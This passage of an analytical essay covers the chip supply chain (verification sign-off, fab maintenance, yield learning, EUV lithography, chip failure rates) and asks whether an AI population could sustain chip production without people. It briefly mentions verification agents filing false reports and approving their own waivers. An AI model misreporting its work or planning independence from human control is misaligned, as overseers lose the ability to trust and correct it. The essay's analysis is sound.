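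Some items on such lists are simply the results of automated tools. Open Se Cura's *Signoff Checklist*, for instance, requires the code to pass an automatic scan for suspicious constructions, but it also requires designers to review new features with the verification and software teams. Exceptions to checklist items are common. OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist*, for a circuit that authenticates messages, marks several early items "Done w/ waivers" and records the standard test categories as planned, with exceptions for security, power and debugging. A script can count these exceptions, but somebody had to decide they were acceptable at that stage.

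Having people review a chip design again costs little compared with a failed tape-out. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a single tape-out costs up to tens of millions of dollars, and that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million in total. Suppose a failed tape-out costs $30 million, and ten engineers spend two weeks on a final review at $10,000 each per week. The review costs $200,000, so it pays for itself if it prevents one failure in 150 projects. If delaying the chip for those two weeks also loses $5 million in sales, the review has to prevent one failure in about six projects. That is a good reason to do most of the reviewing while the other checks are still running.

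Failures are much more common than one in 150. Every two years, Siemens and the Wilson Research Group ask engineers whether the first manufactured version of their chip could go into production, which is called first-silicon success. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips had achieved it, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The others needed at least one respin, in which the chip is revised and manufactured again. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) lists 604 respondents, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were late.

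Five percent of 320 is 16 people. Chance alone probably doesn't explain such a large fall, but the mix of projects might, since designers of processors and AI accelerators were strongly represented. The longer trend is also uncertain. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of about 30 percent, then 24 percent, then 14 percent in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports that the 2024 survey recruited participants in a new way, so part of the last drop may come from asking different people. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it benefits if the problem gets worse.

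Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins. Respondents also named firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing, but Siemens' announcement doesn't give each cause's share. In the 2022 survey, summarised in SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, the leading causes were, in order, logic errors, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. A chip may therefore need a respin even if it works, for example because it draws too much power. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says the decline in first-silicon success up to 2024 was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the operators of large data centres.

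### Could AI take over sign-off?

AI is already common in chip verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of the 604 participants report using it beyond pilot projects, though the survey counts older machine-learning methods as AI. Only 9.0 percent have integrated it broadly across verification. The main barriers include trust and explainability, but not cost.

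The suppliers promise much more. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026) described Cadence's new agent as an assistant that would help engineers verify and sign off their designs. By June, Cadence was advertising full autonomy. In July, Synopsys (2026) announced a fully autonomous verification agent that it says reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster and with 20 percent more coverage. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration*, the agent takes its goals from the specification, the design and existing tests, then directs other agents that write a test plan, run the tests, close the gaps in coverage and debug the failures.

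If those figures hold up on customers' designs, this would save a great deal of labour. But coverage measures how much of a test plan the tests have exercised, and here the agents write the plan. If they misread the specification, they can repeat the mistake in the tests, and coverage can reach 100 percent without exposing it.

The older checking tools that the agents rely on can expose false reports, like those of Yoshioka's agents. This works only if the agent can't loosen the timing targets or approve its own waivers. The protection is also limited to what the tools can check, and they have no information about what a shop will do with its adder.

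AI will probably take over most of the running and debugging of checks, and it could take over much of the review as well, since a capable model might well consider what the adder is for. Good evidence that it could replace the final human decision would be a comparison of respin rates between chips sent to the fab on an agent's approval alone and chips that people had reviewed. Synopsys and Siemens instead advertise speed, coverage and lower costs. Some form of sign-off would be useful even in a supply chain with no people, because a failed tape-out would still waste months of fab time. The reviewer would be another AI system, preferably one that doesn't make the same mistakes as the designer.

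### From the first chips to the customer

When the first chips come back from the fab, engineers mount them on test boards, apply power carefully, check the clocks and try to start the software. This process, called bring-up, can reveal design errors that simulation was too slow to reach. A simulator running 1,000 clock cycles a second would need almost 12 days to simulate one second of a 1 GHz chip's operation. Bring-up also reveals electrical faults that appear only at certain voltages, speeds or temperatures.

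OpenAI credits its models with helping to bring up its Jalapeño chip, so AI can do part of the diagnosis. People still handle the boards and instruments, and they decide whether a fault needs a new tape-out or whether software can work around it. A chip with good early results may still not be ready for production. OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production when it published the chip's performance figures in August 2026.

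Production testing then has to separate the good copies from the bad. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods. For scan tests, designers add circuits that let a tester load chosen values into the chip's logic and read out the results. Software generates the values from models of likely defects, such as a wire stuck at 0. Functional tests run the chip as it would normally run, but engineers lack a good measure of how much of the hardware these tests cover. Machines can run both kinds of test without human help. But longer testing costs more money, so the company has to decide how many bad chips to let through.

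Some weak chips pass at first and fail within weeks or months. Manufacturers use burn-in, which means running chips hot and at high voltage, to try to make the weak ones fail early. For reliability qualification, engineers put a sample of chips through much longer stress and estimate from the results how the design will age. If 300 chips all survive this stress, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 chips with no failures.

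### Chips that go wrong without warning

Vavelidou and colleagues report that roughly one in a thousand chips in large data centres has a fault that causes silent data corruption. Such a chip sometimes computes a wrong result without causing a crash or raising an alarm. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 processors would contain about 16 faulty ones. Meta (2025) describes a case in which a single wrong computation led to missing rows in a data-processing application.

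These chips have already passed the factory's tests, and the ITHICA study helps to explain how. A defective processor can carry out the same instruction twice, with the same inputs, and get it wrong only once, depending on what the rest of the chip is doing. The researchers, from Stanford and Google, built a tool to catch this inconsistency by repeating many of the instructions in an ordinary program and comparing the answers. They ran it on more than 3,000 Google servers known or suspected to be defective, and it exposed 100. Its checks found 39 percent more defective servers than comparing the same programs' final outputs, the usual method. Only one of the servers they analysed would fail when a test repeated a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences, in some cases whole programs.

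Chips can also develop faults after they go into service. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had used to train language models. Burn-in tests before deployment caught only 25 percent of the cases, and 40 percent appeared after about a year. Zheng and Wang's team blames gradual wear, whereas Vavelidou's team attributes such errors mainly to manufacturing defects. The 40 percent amounts to about nine GPUs, too few to settle the disagreement, but testing on the day of delivery was not enough for this fleet.

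The faults are hard to find because they look like software bugs. ByteDance's engineers started the same training job ten times from the same saved point. The first two runs went wrong, the next two were fine, and later ones failed at different steps. Temperature sensors and memory error counts showed nothing unusual, and standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. When the engineers replayed the computation that had exposed a GPU's fault, the error appeared every time on the worst GPU but only about once in 100 million replays on the most elusive one.

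ByteDance now makes its training exactly repeatable. When something looks wrong, an automated system has two groups of GPUs repeat the same steps on the same data and looks for the first difference in their results. The system has dealt with 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour. The method needs no specification, because healthy GPUs of the same design should produce results that are identical to the last bit. It can't detect a mistake in the design, because that would cause the same error in all of them.

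## What do people still do inside a chip factory?

A faulty chip has to be replaced with a new one from a chip factory, or fab. Hardly anyone in a modern fab touches the wafers any more. Hoists on ceiling tracks carry them from one machine to the next in sealed pods that hold up to 25 wafers. Most people in the fab look after the machines and work out why chips fail.

### How the line runs

Wafers that go through the process together are called a lot. Factory software tracks every lot and sends it to a free machine that can do the next step. Scheduling is difficult because each wafer returns to the same kinds of machine many times, so lots at very different stages compete for them. When a lot arrives in its pod, the machine opens the pod and a small robot takes out the wafers. The software then sends the machine a command to load a recipe, which is a stored list of settings such as temperature,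 pressure, gas flow and time. The software can control machines from many makers because they follow shared communication standards. *Why the global semiconductor industry needs SEMI EDA standards* (Golra, 2025) traces these standards back to the early 1980s and SEMI, the chip industry's trade association.

Machines drift as parts wear and residue builds up, so software corrects the recipe between runs. Suppose a machine has been depositing 2 nanometres of film a second, so that a 100-nanometre film takes 50 seconds. The latest film measures only 98 nanometres, which means the rate has fallen to 1.96. A full correction would set the next run to 51.0 seconds, but measurements vary a little by chance, so the software usually makes only part of the correction. If it gives equal weight to the old and new rates, it uses 1.98 nanometres a second and sets the run to 50.5 seconds. It can repeat this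 all night without anyone present, until a part is too worn for any setting to compensate.

### Behind the machines

Replacing worn parts is still mostly manual work. SEMICON Taiwan's *Transforming semiconductor manufacturing & sustainability by automating preventative maintenance using robotics* summarises a talk by Russell Dover of Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment. Dover says nobody has needed to intervene at the front of the machines, where the pods arrive, since fabs introduced overhead transport in the early 2000s, but that there has been little or no automation behind the machines, where technicians do the maintenance.

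Technicians maintain the factory's machines, such as those that etch wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also wears away parts of the machine's chamber and leaves deposits on its walls, which can flake off and ruin chips. Before that happens, technicians take the machine out of production, let air into the chamber, replace the worn parts, clean the walls, close the chamber and pump the air out again. They then run test wafers to check that the machine etches as it did before. Fabs schedule this preventive maintenance using estimates of how long parts last.

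Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency* quotes Pannese, of the software company PDF Solutions, on a robot that moves wafers inside a vacuum chamber. The robot is rated for 11 million movements. At 86,000 a day it would fail after about 127 days, so the fab services it every 90 days. Servicing it three times a year instead of four would stretch the interval to almost 122 days, less than a week before the expected failure. A fab would want sensor data on that robot before taking the risk.

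Pannese estimates that stopping the machine costs about $21 million, roughly the value of the wafers it would process in 24 hours (7,200 at $3,000 each). That seems too high for most stoppages, because the wafers are delayed rather than lost and other machines can often take some of them. Even a fraction of that cost would justify avoiding unnecessary servicing. Yet Semiconductor Engineering's *Predictive maintenance cuts equipment downtime while boosting fab efficiency* reports that fabs have been slower than expected to start using live data to schedule maintenance. The communication standards have gaps, and fabs worry that changing methods will itself cause downtime.

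Some repairs can't wait for scheduled maintenance. Software can stop a machine when its readings go outside their limits, but a technician still has to find and fix the fault, such as a leaking valve. People also install new machines and match them to the old ones, because two machines of the same model rarely give exactly the same result. Engineers adjust them until a batch of wafers can go to either. Other staff look after the pumps, gas lines and water supply. When chips fail, engineers look for the cause, sometimes by cutting a chip open and examining it under an electron microscope.

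All this takes a lot of people, even on an automated line. In 2024, when the US government announced support for three TSMC fabs in Arizona, it expected them to create about 6,000 permanent jobs, or about 2,000 per fab.

### Robots at work and robots on order

A few robots have started on this work. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) reports that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, at its Vermont plant for more than four years. In Singapore, two Spots have made more than 90,000 inspections since April 2026, or roughly 200 a day each. They work in the sub-fab, the area of pumps and pipes that supports the cleanroom. The success rate is 99 percent, so about 900 inspections failed.

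Spot looks for problems but doesn't fix them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Marco da Silva of Boston Dynamics describes the benefit as more "wrench time" for the maintenance team.

Lam's robot Dextro does some of the maintenance. It is an arm on a mobile base, with interchangeable attachments for three tasks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*, it installs consumable parts more than twice as accurately as people do, which improves the etching afterwards. Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research's Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, reports that, according to Lam, several advanced fabs had already deployed it. But Dextro's three tasks are a small part of the upkeep of a fab's hundreds of machines.

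The larger claims are about the future. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026) defines an autonomous factory as one that uses AI in every manufacturing process, which could still employ people. Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* goes further, describing a path to chip fabs with no staff by the same year.

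Samsung's timetable for robots makes the second version look ambitious. 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, reported in South Korea's Electronic Times in November 2026 that Samsung's chip division had set up a robotics team. According to the report, the team will choose outside partners in 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start putting robots into fabs in 2028. The robots would then have two years to take over the work that people still do, which 이 lists as equipment maintenance, parts supply and facility management. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects them to take over preventive maintenance first.

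GlobalFoundries is at a similar stage with humanoid robots and will begin testing Boston Dynamics' Atlas in early 2027. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three big memory-chip makers are working together toward common standards for charging mobile robots. None of these announcements describes a fab that already runs without people.

The industry as a whole expects a longer wait. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* reports a survey in which the average estimate for full automation of preventive maintenance was 8.23 years. SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing* dates the survey behind its white paper on the subject to 2025, which would put full automation in 2033 or 2034. The most common obstacle, named by 87.3 percent of respondents, was equipment not designed for automation. Parts supply is another obstacle. Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM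 Automation* reports that more than 97 percent of component logistics are unsuitable for robots, so a robot that could install a part might still need a person to unpack it.

SEMI concludes that the remaining problem is a lack of common standards, not a lack of technology. *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* (Hirabara, 2026) announces new SEMI task forces to set standards for how maintenance robots communicate and operate safely. But SEMI's business includes writing standards, and its conclusion depends on the kind of robot. A robot with hands as good as a technician's could work on the machines fabs already own and open the boxes parts already come in.

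### Why a new process takes so long to get right

Even if robots could do all the maintenance, a fab would still have to learn how to make each new generation of chips. Yield is usually poor at first, and engineers raise it by finding and removing causes of defects, a process they call yield learning.

A simple model shows how much is at stake. If fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies with none is

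*Y* = *e*^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the area of a die in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With *D* at 0.1, a die of one square centimetre has a yield of 90 percent. A die of eight square centimetres, about as large as the biggest AI dies, has a yield of only 45 percent. If engineers halve the number of defects, the yield of the large die rises to 67 percent, so the fab gets about half as many good chips again from the same wafers and machines. (Real AI chips do somewhat better than the model, because makers can switch off a damaged part and sell the rest.)

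Finding the cause of a defect is hard because the steps affect one another. A cleaning step may leave a trace of moisture that does no harm at first. Hundreds of steps later, a machine heats the wafer and the moisture makes a film lift off. The heating machine is working properly, so its records won't show the cause. Engineers compare the histories of good and bad wafers, guess which step is responsible, change it and run new wafers. AI can search those histories much faster than people, but engineers can't tell whether the guess was right until the new wafers reach the step where the fault appears, or the final tests.

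Suppose a problem takes *n* rounds of this, each depending on the result of the last. If a wafer takes time *w* to get through the fab and the analysis takes time *a*, the total is

*T* = *n*(*w* + *a*).

If each round takes three months to process a wafer and two weeks to analyze the results, five rounds take 17.5 months. An AI system that did the analysis instantly would cut this to 15 months, a saving of one seventh. To save more time, the fab has to run fewer rounds in sequence or shorten each round.

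Parallel lots reduce the number of rounds. If three of the five questions don't depend on one another, the fab can test all three in the first three months. The last two still need separate rounds, so the total is nine months. Parallel lots use more wafers and machine time, and the number of possible experiments grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten settings with two options each can combine in 1,024 ways, so engineers test a selection and use statistics to estimate the rest.

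Short-loop tests shorten each round. Engineers run a wafer through only the steps they suspect, perhaps printing and etching a single layer, and then measure it. If three of the original five rounds could be short loops of ten days each, all five would take about seven months. But a short loop can't reveal a fault that appears only in a later step. The three months for a full run also include time spent waiting for machines. A fab can move an experimental lot to the front of every queue, but this delays customers' lots.

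Better simulation could remove some rounds. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield*, from October 2026, describes a simulation for memory chips, calibrated to the real process. Lam, which sells such software, says the simulation can identify systematic failures with fewer experiments on wafers. If simulation answered two of the five questions, the sequence would fall to nine months. Samsung's digital twin, a simulation of a whole fab, would instead help mainly with day-to-day operations, since NVIDIA, which supplies the technology, lists its uses as planning, detecting anomalies and organising logistics.

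### A Samsung engineer's view

An engineer who has spent more than three years building AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States doubts that simulation can replace these experiments, because people can't simulate causes they don't know exist. Some defects appear only when a fab runs wafers in large volumes, and others may leave no trace in any sensor.

The engineer also argues that automating the remaining jobs would do little for output. Making wafers means repeating the same movements millions of times, and purpose-built machines already do this better than a general-purpose robot would. That leaves maintenance and repair, but a robot would need months of trials before a fab trusted it with this work, because fitting the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. The engineer thinks that even if the robots never made a mistake, the gain from less scrap and higher yield might be under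 one percent.

The engineer accepts forecasts that American fabs could lack tens of thousands of technicians by 2030, but thinks money and better training can solve the shortage. Entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks, and a full qualification takes about two years. Building fabs, making their equipment and running wafer experiments are harder to speed up, so the engineer expects only modestly faster growth even with very capable AI and robots.

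The description of the line agrees with what Dover and 이 report. The claim about technicians is less certain. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment, and the company sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. TSMC later reported yields in Arizona comparable to those in Taiwan, so the shortage was temporary. But it delayed a leading fab for about a year, and a ten-week course would not have replaced the experienced technicians who helped to solve it.

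The argument is also about how much faster a staffed fab could go, which is a separate question from whether it could run without staff. If all maintenance stopped today, the vacuum robots with a rated life of 127 days would all reach their limit within that time, and one last serviced 90 days ago would reach it in 37 days. Since a wafer takes about three months to get through the fab, many of the wafers already on the line would probably never be finished. By Cotra's measure, such a fab falls short of adequacy because its output would soon drop to zero without technicians, even if replacing them with robots would barely raise it.

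### If every semiconductor worker disappeared

Maintenance and yield learning both depend on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

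A modern fab stores many of those settings in its recipes, so the newcomers would inherit them. But they wouldn't know the reasons for the settings or have the experience to correct them when a replacement part or a new batch of chemicals behaves differently. Chipmakers don't always know which details matter either, so Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new fab reproduces everything at the original site that might affect the process, whether or not anyone can explain its effect. The policy supports Lee's point that textbooks are not enough, but it also shows that a company can repeat a process without fully understanding it, as long as a working original exists.

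Lee's "decades" is a guess, and Lee admits to not knowing the industry well. The people in the thought experiment also start with no practice. Cotra's first reply is that companies would already have trained AI systems on the tacit knowledge through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable.

Lee wasn't sure it would be so profitable, since a fab might save little more than salaries. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more fabs to meet the demand for AI chips. That incentive is weaker if the Samsung engineer is right that technicians are not the main constraint. But Samsung is pursuing automation anyway, and Saleem attributes this partly to a costly dispute with its union over bonuses. The same article describes a Samsung platform that shares live process data, the kind of record Cotra's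 reply depends on, with selected partners and feeds it into an AI system for running the factory.

The first reply gives a good reason to expect companies to capture much of this knowledge, but it doesn't show that they will capture enough while there are still experts to learn from. Process data record what the machines did, but not what a technician felt when a bolt was too tight. Robots have done little maintenance so far, so they have little experience to learn from. Rare faults provide few examples, and rival companies keep much of what they know secret from one another.

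Cotra's second reply, which doesn't depend on records, is that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment. People first learned to make chips this way, so the knowledge can clearly be recovered. But recovering it could be slow, because the AI would have to wait for its wafers to be processed. If restarting a process took 20 discoveries, each depending on the one before and each needing a full three-month run, it would take five years even with instant analysis. A very capable system would make better guesses and use more short loops, so it might need far less time. Meanwhile, its machines and the chips it runs on would be wearing out. The more know-how companies had captured beforehand, the fewer discoveries it would have to make in that time.

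## What else must keep running for chips to be made and used?

Even a fab with perfect robots and complete know-how would stop without deliveries, because it buys its machines, wafers, chemicals and electricity from other companies. Its chips are also useless until someone adds memory, packages them, and keeps their servers running. The machine that prints the finest patterns is the hardest to replace of everything a leading fab buys.

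### The EUV machine

ASML's *Strategic report* gives the formula for the smallest feature a lithography machine can print:

*d* = *k*₁*λ*/*NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA*, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and *k*₁ covers the other techniques engineers use to sharpen the image. If *k*₁ is 0.3, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, can print features of about 12 nanometres.

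Light of that wavelength is hard to make. In the machine's light source, a nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum, and a laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and the second turns the disc into a plasma many times hotter than the surface of the sun, which gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light while hydrogen flows past to carry the tin away. Some tin still settles on the mirror, so technicians have to replace the mirror from time to time.

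EUV light is also hard to steer, because air and glass absorb it. The beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors made of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so after ten mirrors less than 3 percent is left. A stronger source therefore lets the machine process more wafers per hour. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025.

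The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's machines. Zeiss says that if a mirror were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of optics, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML says it would effectively be unable to conduct its business if Zeiss stopped deliveries for long.

Zeiss is one of about 900 companies that supply parts for ASML's products. Together they provide about 80 percent of the bill of materials, so ASML provides only about a fifth itself. Many parts come from a single supplier, because EUV components are so specialised that a second one is often uneconomic. The machines also contain magnets made with rare earths. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, then suspended the rules for a year. The machines contain many chips too, some of which come from fabs that use ASML's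 machines.

The Samsung engineer estimates that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and that customers wait 12 to 18 months from order to delivery. To save time, ASML sometimes ships a machine before the final tests and runs them at the customer's site.

The engineer also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines, per quarter in one passage and per year in another. The yearly figure is correct. ASML counted 48 EUV machines in its 2025 sales, up from 44 in 2024. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for 2026. It plans to add 30 percent in 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that ASML expects its planned supply to fall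 short of demand in both years.

Counting machines understates the growth a little, since newer ones are faster. The current standard model prints 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than the previous model.

Somebody has to keep all of them working. ASML has around 10,000 customer-support employees, nearly a quarter of its staff, who look after its EUV, DUV and measuring machines. Nearly all of the PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, are still in use, and ASML wants to keep them going until at least 2035. But suppliers have stopped making some of the electronics, and the engineers who understood the machines are retiring. ASML has had to recover lost documentation, reverse-engineer parts and redesign circuit boards. So even with its staff and archives in place, the company that built the machines can lose some of its knowledge of them in about 30 years.

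### Materials, memory, packaging and power

Wafer makers start with relatively ordinary quartz, turn it into silicon and purify that chemically. They need rare, high-purity quartz mainly for crucibles, though Cotra imagines robots mining it to make wafers. A crucible holds molten silicon at more than 1,400 °C while a machine slowly pulls a single large crystal out of it, and any impurity in the crucible can end up in the crystal. The heat ruins the crucibles, so wafer makers keep needing new ones.

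Much of the world's supply of this quartz comes from one small town, Spruce Pine, North Carolina. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the area, and both companies that mine there stopped work. They restarted within weeks, before chipmakers ran short.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive layer on the wafer, is harder to stockpile because it usually keeps for months rather than years, and its composition has to be exactly right. In early 2019 TSMC used a batch with a faulty ingredient and had to scrap the affected wafers, which it estimated cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. The batch had arrived on time and in full, so a system that only tracked deliveries would not have detected the fault.

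Fabs also use dozens of special gases. The lasers in DUV machines run on a mixture that is mostly neon, and until 2022 two companies in Ukraine purified about half of the neon that chipmakers used. Both stopped when Russia invaded. Prices rose steeply, but chipmakers kept running by using stockpiles, recycling more neon, and buying from other countries.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical wires. It sits right beside the processor because an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The memory makers have their own fabs, with their own machines, recipes and yield problems. By the end of 2025, according to ASML, demand from AI had pushed memory prices to levels not seen in at least a decade.

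Packaging has a similar bottleneck. The base under a high-performance processor has many thin layers of wiring, separated by an insulating film. Nearly all of that film comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that developed it out of its work on the chemistry of seasonings. The film is a tiny part of the price of a server, but without it or a tested replacement, manufacturers couldn't make the base that the processor sits on.

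Finally, fabs and data centres need power plants, cables, switchgear and transformers. Many companies make large transformers, but they build each one to order, and in 2025 American buyers commonly waited two to four years. If a data centre's transformer failed and it had no spare, its chips would have no power until a replacement arrived.

### How long would the existing chips last?

If all these supplies stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working for a while. The best-known public evidence on how often they fail is a log Meta published in 2024, covering 54 days of training a Llama 3 language model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

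Those 220 faults affected about 1.34 percent of the GPUs, if no GPU failed twice. Over a full year, the same rate would give

220/16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 9 percent.

This is a rate of interruptions, and many of the GPUs probably returned to service after a reset or repair. The share that failed permanently must have been lower, but Meta didn't publish it. The rate also varies widely between clusters. Counting every kind of fault, the Llama 3 run had 3.8 interruptions per thousand server-days. In another 2024 paper, Meta reported 6.5 for one of its older research clusters and 2.3 for a second.

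Software handled nearly all of the interruptions by detecting the failed server, moving the work to a spare and restarting from the last saved point. Meta's engineers had to do major work by hand only three times. This kept the training job going, but technicians still had to replace the broken parts, or the cluster would eventually have run out of spares. Newer systems put 72 GPUs in one rack, and if those fail at the same rate of 9 percent a year, each rack will have a GPU fault about every eight weeks.

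Without new supply, a stock of *N* chips that loses a share *p* each year shrinks after *t* years to

*N*(1 − *p*)^*t*.

In the worst case, where every one of those faults is permanent, *p* is 0.09. Half of the chips have failed after a little over seven years, and 39 percent still work after ten. If repairs save two thirds of the faulty chips, *p* is 0.03, and 74 percent still work after ten years. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is optimistic for old hardware. ByteDance's engineers blamed many of their GPU faults on gradual wear.

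The chips might well outlast the equipment they depend on. Fans, pumps and power supplies have moving or ageing parts, although robots could take replacements from servers whose processors had failed. Power plants would need fuel and repairs long before the chips wore out. An AI population that could keep the electricity on would therefore have years, perhaps more than a decade, to start making chips. Until then it would depend on a shrinking stock of them, which falls short of Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency.

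### Would a shorter chain do?

Today's supply chain also serves phones, cars and washing machines. A chain that served only AI systems could be much smaller. For example, if one EUV machine averaged 110 wafers an hour, half its rated speed, and each wafer needed 20 layers printed with EUV light, it would finish about 48,000 wafers a year. At 30 good dies per wafer, that is more than 1.4 million large AI dies.

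A smaller supply chain would still need almost as many kinds of supplier. One EUV machine needs the same kinds of mirrors, lasers and valves as a hundred machines, only fewer of each. Someone would have to maintain Zeiss's polishing and measuring equipment even to replace a few mirrors a year. So cutting production by 99 percent would save a lot of steel and electricity, but it would still take most of the same know-how.

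In the NASA study of a self-replicating lunar factory, a group that met in the summer of 1980 tried to shorten the list itself. They designed a "seed" of about 100 tons that was supposed to build a copy of itself in about a year, and they simplified wherever they could, for example by casting parts from melted lunar rock. Complete closure was the eventual goal, but the first factory could import microelectronics and precision parts such as ball bearings until making them on the Moon became worthwhile.

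The plan relies on imported chips, so it leaves out the hardest part of self-sufficiency, which is making them. But the study shows that a designer can accept lower performance in order to need fewer inputs, and this is also possible with chips.

Cotra suggests an extreme possibility in which AI systems might, in the long run, run on microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria show that something that small can make all of its own parts, but not that it could do the work of a data centre. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and an AI population would need ordinary chips to do the research.

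### Falling back on older chips

A more practical way to simplify the chain is to give up EUV. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process used only DUV machines. These can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so the fab splits a pattern into two or more coarser ones and prints them separately in the same layer. That takes more steps, and each exposure has to line up with the last. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, was made with this process. The V100, released in 2017, was made with an older 12-nanometre process that also didn't use EUV.

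The table compares both with NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, to show how much performance would be lost by going back to them. It uses NVIDIA's figures for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Operations per second | Power | Chips to match one B200 | Power to match one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (EUV) | 2,250 trillion | 1,000 W | 1 | 1,000 W |
| A100 (7 nm, no EUV) | 312 trillion | 400 W | 7.2 | 2,900 W |
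| V100 (12 nm, no EUV) | 125 trillion | 300 W | 18 | 5,400 W |

A data centre whose B200s draw 100 megawatts would thus need A100s drawing about 290 megawatts to do the same work. A B200 contains two large dies and an A100 contains one of similar size, so the fab would also have to make 3.6 times as many good dies.

Part of that gap comes from better design rather than finer printing. If engineers or an AI system designed a new chip for the 7-nanometre process using everything designers have learned since 2020, it would probably beat the A100, and the penalty would be smaller. On the other hand, the B200 is no longer NVIDIA's newest chip, and it gains a further advantage when a model can use floating-point numbers (a computer's version of scientific notation) of only 8 or 4 bits. The A100 handles numbers that short only as integers. About three times the power seems a fair first guess. That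 is a large penalty, but an AI population could live with it. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC already makes processors of this class without EUV, because export controls stop it from buying EUV machines.

Going much further back would not work. In the mid-1990s, when the PAS 5500 was new, a Pentium Pro did about 200 million calculations a second on roughly 35 watts. Matching one B200 would take 11 million of them and nearly 400 megawatts. This comparison is unfair because the Pentium Pro was not built for AI and worked with more precise numbers. But even a modern design that was a hundred times more efficient on the same process would need about 4 megawatts to match one B200.

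A fab that gives up EUV no longer needs tin droplets or EUV mirrors, but it still needs almost everything else, including pure wafers, photoresist, etching machines, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The memory doesn't have to depend on EUV either, since the American company Micron made several generations of memory chips without it. The fab would again need neon for its lasers. ASML also buys the lenses for its DUV machines from Zeiss, so a fab avoiding Zeiss would need another maker's machines. Canon and Nikon both compete with ASML in DUV, but of the two only Nikon makes the immersion machines that a 7-nanometre process needs, which put water between the lens and the wafer.

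### Single suppliers and substitutes

Only a few links in the chain have a single supplier. Most have several, although it can take a long time to switch.

| Link | Suppliers | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | DUV machines and older chips, at about three times the power |
| Optics for ASML | Zeiss | Nikon's DUV machines, which use Nikon's own lenses |
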